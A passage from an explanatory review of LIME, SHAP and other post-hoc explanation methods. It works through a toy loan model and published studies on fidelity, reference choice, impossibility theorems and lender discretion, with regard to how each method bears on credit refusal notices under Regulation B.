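For the law students, the surrogates matched the neural network's predictions 21.4 percentage points less often for the worst-served group than for students overall. The gaps were smaller for logistic regression, probably because a linear surrogate suits a nearly linear model. The gaps grew when the researchers restricted LIME to fewer features, which lenders would have to do to keep a notice short.

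None of these datasets contains loan applications, but the loan model shows how such a gap could arise in lending. Suppose that everyone the lender refuses has a short history and high utilisation. Refused applicants in one group also tend to have a delinquency, while those in another tend to have many inquiries instead. The surrogate with equal weights reproduces the refusals in the first group, with a score of −2.0, but gives −2.5 for those in the second and would approve the loans. The lender would then be explaining the second group's refusals with a surrogate that contradicts them, even though neither the surrogate nor the model uses group membership.

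Balagopalan and colleagues tried to reduce the gaps by fitting each surrogate twice, giving extra weight the second time to the samples it had got wrong. This helped with the neural networks on three of the four datasets, but gaps of one to two points remained in some cases. They separately retrained two of the networks to treat the groups more equally, which reduced most of the gaps but did not eliminate them. The group with the least faithful explanations was not always the minority, so a lender could not safely guess which applicants' explanations to check.

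More recent work compares groups on more than fidelity. *GESD* (2026) measures whether explanations are less stable for one group than for another. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that equal attributions would not be enough, because people in every group must also be able to understand and act on an explanation.

### Repairs and their limits

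The simplest repair is to draw more samples. Garreau and von Luxburg proved for linear models that LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows, and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) extended the result to any model. Zhou and colleagues propose using a statistical test to decide when there are enough samples to separate two competing features. They cap the number of samples because the test might never separate features that are equally important. History and utilisation are such a pair, so if the lender used a wide kernel and wanted three reasons, chance would decide which of the two was listed with delinquency and inquiries.

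Taking more samples removes only the random part of the error. The table of kernel widths above uses every kind of applicant rather than a sample, and the reasons still change with σ. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) varied the sample size in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, and LIME did worse than their methods throughout on the measure of error that those methods aim to reduce.

Stability checks have a similar limitation. Visani and colleagues point out that explanations can agree with each other without being close to the model. *Green LIME* notes that fixing the random seed, the number that determines the software's random draws, removes the variation. A lender that did this would give the same reasons every time, but those reasons would come from one arbitrary draw.

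Another option is to report how well the surrogate fits the model. Ribeiro and colleagues recommended this because a model may be so non-linear near a case that no linear explanation is faithful. Reporting the fit would help to identify the worst explanations. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's median R² was 0.545, and 20.3% of explanations were below 0.5. A lender could decline to use explanations below that threshold.

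However, a surrogate can fit well and still give the wrong reasons. When the same study grouped ages into a few broad bands, LIME's coefficient for age changed by more than the random variation between runs, but the median R² hardly changed. In Burger's test on 250 cases from census data, changing how LIME drew its samples also altered the coefficients without a comparable change in fit. In the loan example, the surrogate has an R² of 0.95 at a width of 0.75 but still wrongly predicts that a longer history would not have secured the loan.

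Making the samples more realistic is also difficult. Burger added random noise to census records and found that about 73% of the resulting records were impossible, with values such as negative capital gains. Preserving the correlations between features did not lower this figure. Resampling real records would avoid impossible values, but it would give the surrogate little information about feature combinations that are rare in the data.

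Koriche and colleagues also found that LIME's surrogate often fails to reproduce the model's output for the case it is explaining, so they require their own surrogates to match the model exactly at that point. In the loan example, the surrogate with equal weights gives the applicant a score of 0.5 instead of 1.5. Adding the requirement changes the coefficients to 2.4 for both history and utilisation, 3.4 for delinquency and 2.9 for inquiries. This corrects the applicant's score but leaves the reasons in the same order.

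Sampling around the decision boundary, as Laugel and colleagues do, suits refusal notices better because it shows what separates the applicant from someone the lender would approve. But there may be several such people. The loan applicant has two equally close approved neighbours, one without the short history and one without the high utilisation. A narrow surrogate around the first gives history a coefficient of almost 4 and utilisation almost 0, while one around the second gives the reverse.

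A final possibility is a nonlinear surrogate. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) fits one to samples close to the case and reports significantly lower errors than LIME on every dataset and model tested. For the loan model, adding one term for the combination of history and utilisation would make the surrogate exact at any kernel width. The lender could then report the combination as one reason. If the notice had to list the factors separately, the lender would still need a rule for dividing the 4 points between them.

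## Shapley-value attributions (SHAP)

LIME has no rule of its own for dividing the 4 points that a short history and high utilisation add only in combination, but Shapley values provide one. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. To explain a model's output, one treats the features as the participants and the output as the proceeds. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP software made this approach popular after 2017.

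Unlike LIME, SHAP can give exact results. But someone first has to choose a case to compare the applicant with and which model output to divide among the features. In the loan example, either choice can change the reasons in the notice.

### The formula

The calculation starts from a reference profile, which is the comparison case. One switches its features to the applicant's values one at a time and records how much the score changes at each switch. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders of switching:

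φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes feature i. The value function v(S) is the model's score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have the reference values. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

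Suppose the reference profile for the loan applicant has none of the four factors. It scores −8 and the applicant scores 1.5, so there are 9.5 points to divide. Delinquency adds 3 points in all 24 orders, and inquiries add 2.5. History adds 4 points in the 12 orders where utilisation has already switched and nothing in the other 12, so it gets the average, 2 points. Utilisation gets 2 points for the same reason. The four values, 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, sum to 9.5.

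This is the only rule with four properties, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the whole difference in score.
- **Symmetry:** two features that always make the same difference get the same value, as history and utilisation do here.
- **Uninformativeness:** a feature that never makes a difference gets zero. Income would get zero in the loan model.
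- **Additivity:** if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's value is the sum of its values in those two.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair and colleagues use three steps to turn Shapley values into the reasons for a refusal. Wells Fargo later applied for a patent on the procedure, according to Shanklin and colleagues.

1. Group features that measure nearly the same thing, and switch each group's features together.
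2. Choose a reference profile that the lender would approve. It could have very good values on every feature, or more typical ones such as the medians. It could also be the point on the approval boundary closest to the applicant, or the closest one that differs only in features the applicant can change.
3. Calculate the values, rank the groups, and name the largest as the principal reasons.

With K groups, the model must score 2^K combinations of applicant and reference. That is 16 combinations for the loan model and about a million for 20 groups, which Nair and colleagues still consider feasible.

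They tested the procedure on simulated records of 50,000 credit-card customers, using a neural network with ten features. One refused applicant had an 86% probability of default, compared with 1.6% for the reference. When they treated the features separately, three measures of overdue debt accounted for 31%, 29% and 17% of the difference in log-odds, and the age of the applicant's credit accounted for 26%. A notice with two reasons would have listed overdue debt twice. After grouping, overdue debt accounted for 76% and credit age for 30%, with small offsets from other groups. The notice would then list both.

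With the same reference as before and each factor in its own group, the procedure selects delinquency and inquiries for the loan applicant. Clearing either one alone would not reverse the refusal, and someone with only those two factors would get the loan.

The lender could avoid this result by grouping history and utilisation, which together would be worth 4 points and rank first. But Nair and colleagues group correlated features, and these two interact, which does not make them correlated.

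The result also depends on the scale. Nair and colleagues prefer to divide the difference in log-odds, because models tend to be simpler on that scale, but they note that the method also works with probabilities. In the loan example, dividing the probability of default gives 22.4 percentage points each to history and utilisation, 20.0 to delinquency and 17.0 to inquiries. The notice would then name history and utilisation, even though the model, applicant and reference are the same. The probability stays low until most of the factors are present, so the last switch in each order raises it much more than the earlier ones do, and at that stage history or utilisation adds 4 points.

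### Sampling error

A model with hundreds of features has too many combinations of features to try them all. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, runs the model on a sample of them and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. This is similar to LIME, but KernelSHAP chooses the weights so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values. TreeSHAP works only with decision trees and models that combine them, such as XGBoost. It uses the structure of the trees to calculate the values without sampling combinations.

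Sampling error is an approximation error, so more computation brings the estimate closer to the correct answer. *Adalina* (2026) proves upper limits on the number of model runs that two versions of KernelSHAP need for a given accuracy. These limits grow with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving that error makes them about four times as high.

The loan model is small enough not to need sampling, but it shows how sampling can change a notice. If the lender drew ten orders at random, there would be a 34% chance that history or utilisation ranked above inquiries and replaced it in the notice. With 100 draws, the chance would be about 1%. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026), a study of an AI hiring platform, used 500 draws for each value.

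Grouping can introduce another error, because a group's Shapley value is generally not the sum of its members' values (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*). In the Wells Fargo example, the separate values of the three overdue-debt features add up to 4.55, but the group's value is 4.48. A lender that runs TreeSHAP on individual features and adds up the results therefore only approximates the grouped values, even though TreeSHAP does not sample combinations.

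### The choice of reference

The Shapley values explain why the applicant scored higher than the reference, so the question they address depends on which reference is chosen. The values are exact for each reference, and more computation cannot determine which question to ask. The table shows the loan applicant's values for several references. The two references that are averages weight all kinds of applicant equally.

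| Reference | Its score | H | U | D | Q | Largest values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adverse factors | −8 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | D, Q |
| Average of all sixteen kinds of applicant | −4.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | H, U and D tied |
| Average of the thirteen approved kinds | −5.15 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 1.62 | 1.35 | H, U |
| Same as the applicant, but with low utilisation | −2.5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | U |

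SHAP usually compares a case with the average over a sample of data, as in the second row. The hiring study, for example, drew its comparison cases from 172,242 applications. The first row uses a very strong profile, like the one in the Wells Fargo illustration, and is the only one of the four rows where inquiries rank in the top two.

Shanklin and colleagues recommend a reference close to the approval threshold, but that leaves many options. Sudjianto (a co-author of the Wells Fargo paper) and Burakov compared two ways of choosing such references. They simulated credit records, trained a model on them, and explained each refusal by comparing the applicant with 50 people who had barely passed. They picked these people either at random or by similarity to the applicant, measured by how often the model's decision trees sorted both into the same final branch.

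Switching between the two versions changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true formula behind the simulated defaults changed it for only about 7%. So the choice between two reasonable reference groups mattered much more than the model's errors.

One applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on a payment and was using 53% of the available card limit. When the applicant was compared with the random group, delinquency contributed 1.87 to the difference in log-odds and card use contributed −0.07. When the applicant was compared with the similar group, delinquency contributed 0.61 and card use 1.14. Everyone in the similar group also had a delinquency, but they used only 27% of their limits on average. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change in attributions was unusually large.

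The second-largest contribution in the random comparison came from the age of the credit file, which was more than 24 years old. The simulation was designed so that a young file reduces risk when card use is high, and the model had learned this. A notice with two reasons would have listed the person's very long credit history as counting against them, which is faithful to the model but not at all plausible.

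### Correlated features

When the reference is a sample of people, the method also needs a way to fill in the features that have not yet switched. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes two approaches. The interventional approach takes these values from the sample without regard to the applicant's other features. The conditional approach takes them only from people who share the applicant's values for the features already switched. If only delinquency has switched, the conditional approach averages over people with a delinquency, whose utilisation may also be higher than usual.

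The conditional approach can credit a feature that the model does not use. Suppose the applicants with low incomes are exactly those with a delinquency. The loan model ignores income, but learning that an applicant has a low income still raises their expected score, because it implies a delinquency. With the average of all applicants as the reference, the conditional approach would give delinquency and income 0.75 points each, while the interventional approach would give 1.5 to delinquency and nothing to income. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* notes that the properties listed earlier are guaranteed for the conditional version only if the features are independent.

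Kumar and colleagues also show that adding a redundant feature can change the conditional values of the others. Suppose the lender adds a feature for whether the applicant's oldest account is recent, and it always matches the short-history feature. The conditional value of utilisation rises from 1.5 to 1.67, while that of history drops from 1.5 to 0.67 and the new feature also gets 0.67. Utilisation becomes the leading reason, although every applicant's score is unchanged.

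The choice between these approaches depends mostly on the question being asked. A researcher who wants to know which features carry information about the outcome, as with the gene measurements earlier, may prefer the conditional version. A lender has good reason to prefer the interventional version, because Regulation B forbids naming a factor that the system did not score.

The conditional version requires estimates of how the features depend on each other for up to 2^n sets of features, which adds approximation error on top of the choice of which question to answer. The interventional version avoids these estimates but runs the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur in real life. Sudjianto and Burakov reduce this problem by switching card balance, limit and utilisation together, since utilisation is the ratio of balance to limit, but they did not check whether the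 combinations across groups were realistic.

According to Kumar and colleagues, KernelSHAP's definition is conditional, but the software assumes that features are independent, so it actually estimates the interventional version. Whether that counts as an error depends on which version the user wanted.

### Objections to the values as measures of importance

Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are poorly suited to measuring feature importance in general. One of their objections is that the values do not show people how to get a better result. In their example, a model has a single feature x and outputs 2 − (x − 1)². Both x and the output average 0 across the population. Someone with x = 1 has an output of 2, so x gets a Shapley value of 2. If a higher output is better, this person might try to raise x further, but their output is already the highest possible.

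A Shapley value could mislead the loan applicant in the same way, because it averages the effect of clearing a factor alone with the effects of clearing it when other factors are cleared too.

Kumar and colleagues also criticise the additivity property, which game theorists have described as "mathematically convenient". Dropping it would allow other ways of dividing the output. In their example, a model multiplies several independent features, each averaging zero. Every feature gets an equal share of the output, even if one has a far more extreme value than the others.

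Their remaining concern is that the average output, used as the point of comparison, may not match any real case. In the loan model the average score is −4.25, which none of the sixteen kinds of applicant has. An applicant would be unlikely to ask, "Why did I score 1.5 instead of −4.25?" The Wells Fargo procedure avoids this problem by comparing the applicant with an approved profile.

### Irrelevant features with large values

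*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) shows that exact Shapley values can rank a feature that is irrelevant to a decision above all the relevant ones. A feature is irrelevant in this sense if it belongs to no minimal set of feature values that guarantees the decision.

The main example has four features, each either 0 or 1. The output is 1 if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise. In the case to explain, all four features are 0, so the output is 0. The first feature is irrelevant because the output stays 0 whatever its value, as long as the other three are 0. Changing any one of those three alone would change the output to 1. But the first feature has a Shapley value of 0.17 and the others have −0.12 each, so the irrelevant feature has the largest absolute value.

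Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. In 62% of these functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. The problem is less common for individual decisions. They found it for about 10% of inputs, and an irrelevant feature had the largest value for about 0.2%. Most of these functions are also unlike credit models, which lenders often design so that more missed payments can never reduce the predicted risk.

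*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem can occur with any number of yes/no features. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism from models with yes/no outputs to those with numerical ones, including models whose output cannot change abruptly. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two features. If the first feature is 1, the output is 1 regardless of the second. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 or 1.5, depending on the second. When both features are 1, the first alone determines the output, yet its Shapley value is 0, while the second feature's is 0.25.

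This problem would remain with a single reference profile. If both features are 0 in the reference, the first gets 0.5 and the second gets 1, so the Wells Fargo procedure would rank the irrelevant feature first. However, the example depends on the first feature raising the output in some cases and lowering it in others. Nair and colleagues recommend that lenders prevent such reversals for features whose effect should have a known direction, such as missed payments.

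The loan model has a milder version of the problem. Suppose an applicant's only adverse factor is a short history. Low utilisation alone guarantees approval, and so does the absence of both delinquencies and inquiries, so the short history is irrelevant. SHAP still gives it a value of 0.5 when the reference is the average of all applicants, as if it had made this applicant riskier. The value is zero if the reference has no adverse factors.

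### Replies and amended scores

The best reply is that these values are correct answers to a different question, which is how knowing a feature's value changes the average output. In the four-feature example, the average output over all inputs is 3/16, and it rises to 3/8 when the first feature is known to be 0. The Shapley value accurately reflects this rise. Marques-Silva and Huang ask which features hold the output at 0 for this input, and the first feature is not one of them. An explanation is unfaithful only if it presents the answer to one question as the answer to the other.

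The critics have moved closer to this view. In 2023 Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values for explanations "fundamentally flawed". Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, instead blame SHAP's value function and propose replacements for it that keep Shapley's formula. One of these gives a set of features the value 1 if fixing them guarantees the decision and 0 otherwise. They report that their new definition avoids all the known bad cases. In the two-feature example, the first feature now gets 1 and the second gets 0.

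For the loan applicant, a set of factors guarantees refusal only if it contains history, utilisation, and either delinquency or inquiries. The amended values are 5/12 each for history and utilisation and 1/12 each for delinquency and inquiries. A notice based on these values would name history and utilisation, either of which could have reversed the decision alone.

These scores have drawbacks too. They ignore how much each factor adds to the model's score, so delinquency and inquiries come out equal. They also require the lender to establish which sets of features guarantee a decision, which is much harder for a large model. And they do not make the original values more accurate, because they measure each feature's role in the decision rather than its contribution to the model's score. That may well make them more suitable for refusal notices, which are supposed to explain the decision.

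Another reply is that Regulation B prescribes no single method, so the law does not require a particular answer. Shapley values calculated with an approved profile, or by the interventional method, give zero to any factor the model ignores, so they cannot produce the clearest kind of violation except through sampling error. In the FinRegLab tests described earlier, SHAP tools did much better than LIME on complex models. A notice naming delinquency and inquiries would therefore be defensible, even though it omits both decisive factors.

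### Conclusions about the data

An attribution that is faithful to a model can still mislead people about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. Of these, 42% used the explanations to draw conclusions about the data, such as which features make customers leave. In the paper's simulations, which used data with known linear relationships, the explanations often got even the direction of an effect wrong.

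Part of the reason is that a feature's Shapley value depends on the person's own value for that feature as well as on the feature's general effect. In a linear model with independent features and the average case as the reference, the Shapley value is the feature's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average. A feature that raises risk therefore gets a negative Shapley value for anyone below the average. In the loan model, where delinquencies raise the score, an applicant with no delinquency gets −1.5 for that factor when half of all applicants have one. Dividing each Shapley value by the person's difference from the average helps, but Ragodos and colleagues found that it does not fully solve the problem, because the model may also have learned the relationships imperfectly.

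Sudjianto and Burakov measured a related gap in their simulation. They calculated how much an applicant's card balance, limit and utilisation reveal about the risk of default once the rest of the credit file is known. For refused applicants, this information raised the log-odds of default by 0.19 on average, while its average Shapley value was 0.42. High card use often goes along with missed payments and many inquiries, so it adds less information than its share of the score suggests. A lender could truthfully name card use as the main reason for a refusal even if it added little to what the rest of the file already showed about the applicant's risk.

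## Limits shared by local explanations made after training

LIME can give wrong reasons because its surrogate only approximates the model, and SHAP can give misleading ones even when it calculates its values exactly. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) study mathematically whether a better method could avoid both problems or whether they arise in any attempt to explain a complex model one case at a time. They conjecture that local explanations can be useful for every case only if the model is already simple, and prove one version of this for tabular data.

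### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues start from the idea that a useful explanation must reveal more about the model than its output does. The recipient already knows something about the model, such as that it is a decision tree, which leaves a set of possible models. The applicant's score narrows this set to F_predict, the models that would give the applicant that score. The explanation may narrow it further to F_explain, the models for which the same explanation would be correct.

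Ruling out a few models is not enough. To be informative, an explanation must also limit how the model could treat other people. Formally, for a random sample S of people,

Pr(F_explain allows fewer combinations of outputs on S than F_predict) > 0

For practically any finite sample of people, an uninformative explanation rules out none of the combinations of outputs that were possible before it.

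A faithful explanation can be uninformative. A lender that explained a score of 1.5 by repeating that the score was 1.5 would describe its model accurately but tell the applicant nothing new.

How much an explanation rules out depends on what the recipient already knows. Suppose the loan applicant knows that the lender considers only the four yes/no factors, but not how it combines them. There are 65,536 possible decision rules, and 32,768 of them lead to a refusal for this applicant. The lender then states truthfully that it would have approved the loan if card utilisation had been low. That statement reduces the possible rules to 16,384, but it settles the decision for only one other kind of applicant and leaves the remaining fourteen kinds open.

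Now suppose the applicant also knows that none of the factors ever counts in anyone's favour. Only 167 possible rules would then refuse this applicant, and the lender's statement reduces them to 19. The statement also settles the decision for eight kinds of applicant instead of one, because if low utilisation is enough for approval for someone with all three of the other factors, it must be enough for everyone.

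### Results for the main methods

Günther and colleagues prove results of this kind for several methods, including gradients and anchors. Gradients measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. An anchor is a rule that the applicant's case satisfies, such as "utilisation above 60% and at least one delinquency", together with the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same decision.

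| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even one with limited slope | a function whose slope is limited and cannot change abruptly |
| SHAP (interventional) | a decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one feature each | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
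| Anchor without exceptions | – | a tree, even of unlimited depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function | a tree of limited depth, or a function of limited slope if the lender also reports the counterfactual's score |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | a tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function |

The negative results all arise because an arbitrarily complex model can satisfy the explanation on a tiny part of the data and do anything elsewhere.

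SHAP has this problem too, even though it compares the applicant with a whole reference population. The Shapley values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. If the features are continuous, practically nobody else shares one, so a deep enough tree can produce the right Shapley values and still give any outputs for everyone else. The problem remains even for a model that adds up a separate term for each feature. SHAP recovers each term exactly for such a model, up to a constant, but the contribution of a utilisation of 53.1% cannot be inferred from that of 53.2% if the term can jump between them.

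Counterfactuals have a similar weakness. Suppose a lender measures utilisation as a percentage and states that it would have approved the applicant at 29%. If its model is complex enough, it might still refuse at 28%. The applicant could rule this out by knowing that the score changes by at most 0.1 per percentage point and that the score at 29% would have been −2.7. The threshold is −2.197, so the lender would also approve the applicant at any utilisation within 5 points of 29%. Without the reported score, the applicant would not know whether 29% was only just low enough.

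Two of the explanations in the table are informative even for very complex models. If a counterfactual is the nearest one possible, everyone closer to the applicant than that counterfactual gets the same decision as the applicant. An anchor without exceptions also fixes the decision for everyone it covers. The problem therefore affects only local explanations that guarantee nothing about a whole region of cases. But most counterfactual software searches for a close alternative without proving that it is the closest.

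Günther and colleagues show that any finite number of explanations remains uninformative for the same classes of complex models if the anchors do not overlap. So a consumer group that pooled its members' explanations could not be certain how the lender would treat anyone else.

However, certainty is a demanding standard. If a thousand explanations all pointed to high utilisation, the group would have good evidence about the next applicant, but not proof. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic conclusions for future work. Their theorems also assume continuous features, but credit files contain many counts, such as the number of recent inquiries, and thousands of applicants have the same count.

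The positive results are weak because an explanation can count as informative while containing very little information. The proof for trees of limited depth uses the fact that a tree of depth K has at most 2^K different outputs. The explanation therefore might not restrict the outputs for any sample much smaller than 2^K people, which is eight at depth 3 and about a million at depth 20. Günther and colleagues regard informativeness as necessary for a good explanation but far from sufficient.

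### Questions that attributions cannot answer

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, reach a similar conclusion by considering specific questions. Someone might want to know whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output, or whether small changes in it matter at all. Their main theorem applies to attributions with two properties:

- **Completeness:** this is efficiency under another name, so the attributions add up to the whole difference in output.
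- **Linearity:** if the model adds up a separate term for each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's term.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference case to the actual one. The theorem also requires that the model could be any function in a rich class, including functions made of a few straight pieces. Neural networks easily satisfy this condition. The theorem further requires that the reference include cases outside the range of changes in question.

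Under these assumptions, any rule for answering a yes/no question from a feature's attribution satisfies

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

These are the worst-case probabilities of answering correctly when the true answer is yes and when it is no. A coin toss gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the attribution cannot be guaranteed to do better than guessing.

For example, suppose the lender had instead used a loan model with no interaction, −8 + 2H + 2U + 3D + 2.5Q. The applicant's score would still be 1.5, and with a reference that has none of the four factors, the Shapley values would still be 2, 2, 3 and 2.5. But clearing high utilisation would lower the score only to −0.5, and the lender would still refuse. In the original model, the same change would lower the score to −2.5, and the lender would approve the loan. An applicant who saw only the score and the attribution could not tell which model the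 lender used, or whether paying down the cards would be enough.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested how often attributions fail in practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and explained 20 cases per network. They checked if each feature's attribution correctly predicted whether raising or lowering the feature, by up to 10% of its range, would give the higher output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably.

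The FinRegLab study found that SHAP did much better than LIME on complex credit models, which seems to contradict this result, but the two studies used different tests. FinRegLab changed four features at once in a favourable direction, while Bilodeau and colleagues made smaller changes to one feature and tested whether the attribution revealed the direction of the effect. Shapley values compare the applicant with a reference that may be far from the applicant, so they are poorly suited to questions about small changes.

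### Disagreement between methods

Each method captures something different about a model, so data scientists who try several often get conflicting answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements between methods.

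The interviewees cared most about the top features, their order, and whether each one counted for or against the prediction. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the denial according to one explanation and against it according to another. All but one said the numbers are not comparable between methods.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. For the loan applicant from earlier sections, the Shapley values are (2, 2, 3, 2.5) and the separate effects of clearing each factor are (4, 4, 3, 2.5). With k = 2, the agreement is zero, because the Shapley values rank delinquency and inquiries highest, while the separate effects rank history and utilisation highest. The agreement is two thirds with k = 3 and complete with k = 4. The choice of method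 can therefore matter more when a notice lists fewer factors.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four real datasets and eight models, and found that disagreement between methods was common across types of model and data. They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

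Two explanations that disagree may both be faithful, since each may be an exact answer to a different question. The more worrying finding is that the people who run these tools had no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations. Measures of faithfulness offer limited help because they also disagree with each other.

### When the explainer has opposing interests

A developer looking for a bug can try several explanation methods and keep whatever proves useful. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call this a cooperative context, because everyone wants the same thing. In their terms, a loan refusal is an adversarial context, because the applicant may want to contest the decision, while the lender produces the explanation and wants the decision to stand.

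Their legal argument is that the law requires explanations so that people can trust, contest or change decisions, and that explanations serve these purposes only if they are true. But a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, only various ways to summarise its behaviour. A lender can choose the summary that suits it without stating anything false. Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that give it this freedom:

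- the explanation method;
- the method's settings, such as LIME's kernel width;
- the model itself, since many models may be about equally accurate;
- the reference data.

Medical data on diabetes illustrate the third choice. A linear model and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could give quite different explanations even where the models agreed. Counterfactuals also leave room for choice. In a commonly used credit dataset, each person had more than 100 of them.

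Researchers have shown that a dishonest provider can go further and use explanations to hide what a model relies on. But the main argument also applies to honest providers. A lender that tried several reasonable methods and adopted the one that drew the fewest complaints might never realise that it was avoiding giving uncomfortable reasons.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that if society will not accept this discretion, it must forbid opaque models for the decisions in question. They wrote before the EU adopted the AI Act and before the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment. But that judgment does little to restrict the discretion that concerns them, which is the freedom to choose among accurate descriptions.

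The argument probably overstates how far the interests of lenders and applicants diverge. A lender profits from applicants who learn how to qualify and come back, so it has some reason to give useful advice. Its incentives are worst when the real reason would expose it to a discrimination claim, and preventing discrimination is one of the main purposes of the American notices.

### Actual reasons and rationalisations

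In *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, Babic and Cohen (2023) doubt that these methods can provide actual reasons. They call the explanations "insincere-by-design" because a second model produces them after the first has made the decision.

In Babic and Cohen's main example, a fictional law school uses a neural network to select students by their college grades and scores on the LSAT admission test. A straight line approximates the network's boundary well near an LSAT score of 165. At 175, the line puts the minimum grade average at about 3.0, but the network requires 3.4. A rejected applicant who relied on the line might aim for 3.1 and be rejected again. LIME would fit a separate line for each applicant, but Babic and Cohen object that the rule given to one rejected applicant might then have admitted another.

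They also compare explanation software to a court clerk who does not know why a judge denied someone parole. The clerk notices that everyone who received parole that morning had a high-school equivalency diploma, and tells the defendant that he was denied because he lacked one. The pattern is real, but it may not have influenced the judge's decision.

This comparison is unfair to the better methods, because LIME and SHAP can run the model on altered cases, which is like asking the judge whether a diploma would have changed the outcome. The objection to using a second model applies much more to LIME than to SHAP, because exact interventional Shapley values come directly from the real model's outputs. Their weakness is that other exact calculations give different reasons. Giving two applicants different reasons isn't necessarily insincere, either. The loan model can refuse an applicant with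 no delinquency because of inquiries, and one with no inquiries because of a delinquency.

Babic and Cohen consider a reply by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who argues that people need a legitimate justification for a decision, not necessarily its actual cause. On this view, a bank could cite any acceptable reason that fits the facts, such as a low credit score. This resembles Górski's view that organisations should justify their decisions as judges do. Babic and Cohen answer that someone who wants a different result next time needs to know the reason that decided this one. They accept that the law cannot require judges to disclose their actual motives, because judges may not know them. But they argue that the law can require more of an organisation, because it can choose a model whose reasons people can read directly. Regulation B already requires American lenders to give the principal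 reasons for the action taken, so they could not rely on Hadfield's reply.

### Fixing the method in advance

A regulator could remove much of the lender's freedom by prescribing one method, its settings and the reference group. Sudjianto and Burakov found that the leading reason often depends on the reference group, so preventing lenders from choosing the group they prefer could be a considerable improvement. A fixed rule would also give each notice a definite meaning that an auditor could check.

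Bordt and colleagues reply that the lender could still influence the reasons by choosing among equally accurate models. The objection is fair if the aim is to eliminate discretion, but less fair if the aim is faithfulness, because a lender that switches models decides on a different basis, and a faithful explanation should change too.

More seriously, the regulator might prescribe a method that explains the wrong thing. If the regulator chose Shapley values with a reference that has no adverse factors, every lender using the loan model would leave both decisive factors out of this applicant's notice. Before choosing a method, the regulator would have to decide whether notices should explain what raised the score or what would have changed the decision.

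### Giving auditors access to the model

Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor who can run the lender's model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model directly, for example by comparing its decisions across groups. With access to the source code and training data, the auditor could also check whether the lender had implemented its explanation method properly, but not whether it had chosen the "correct" method, since there may not be one.

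Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the model's slope has a known limit, enough direct, random tests will reveal with high probability whether the output is sensitive to a feature. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a relevant sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features tested together, so this approach would not work for all the features of a large credit model at once.

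An auditor who can test the model directly does not need explanations, but an applicant still does, because applicants usually cannot run the model. The auditor can also use direct tests to check an explanation if it makes a claim that is easy to test. For example, one run of the model is enough to check whether the lender would have approved a loan applicant if their credit utilisation had been low. But the auditor cannot check whether delinquency was a "principal reason" until someone defines "principal reason".

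### Simpler models in practice

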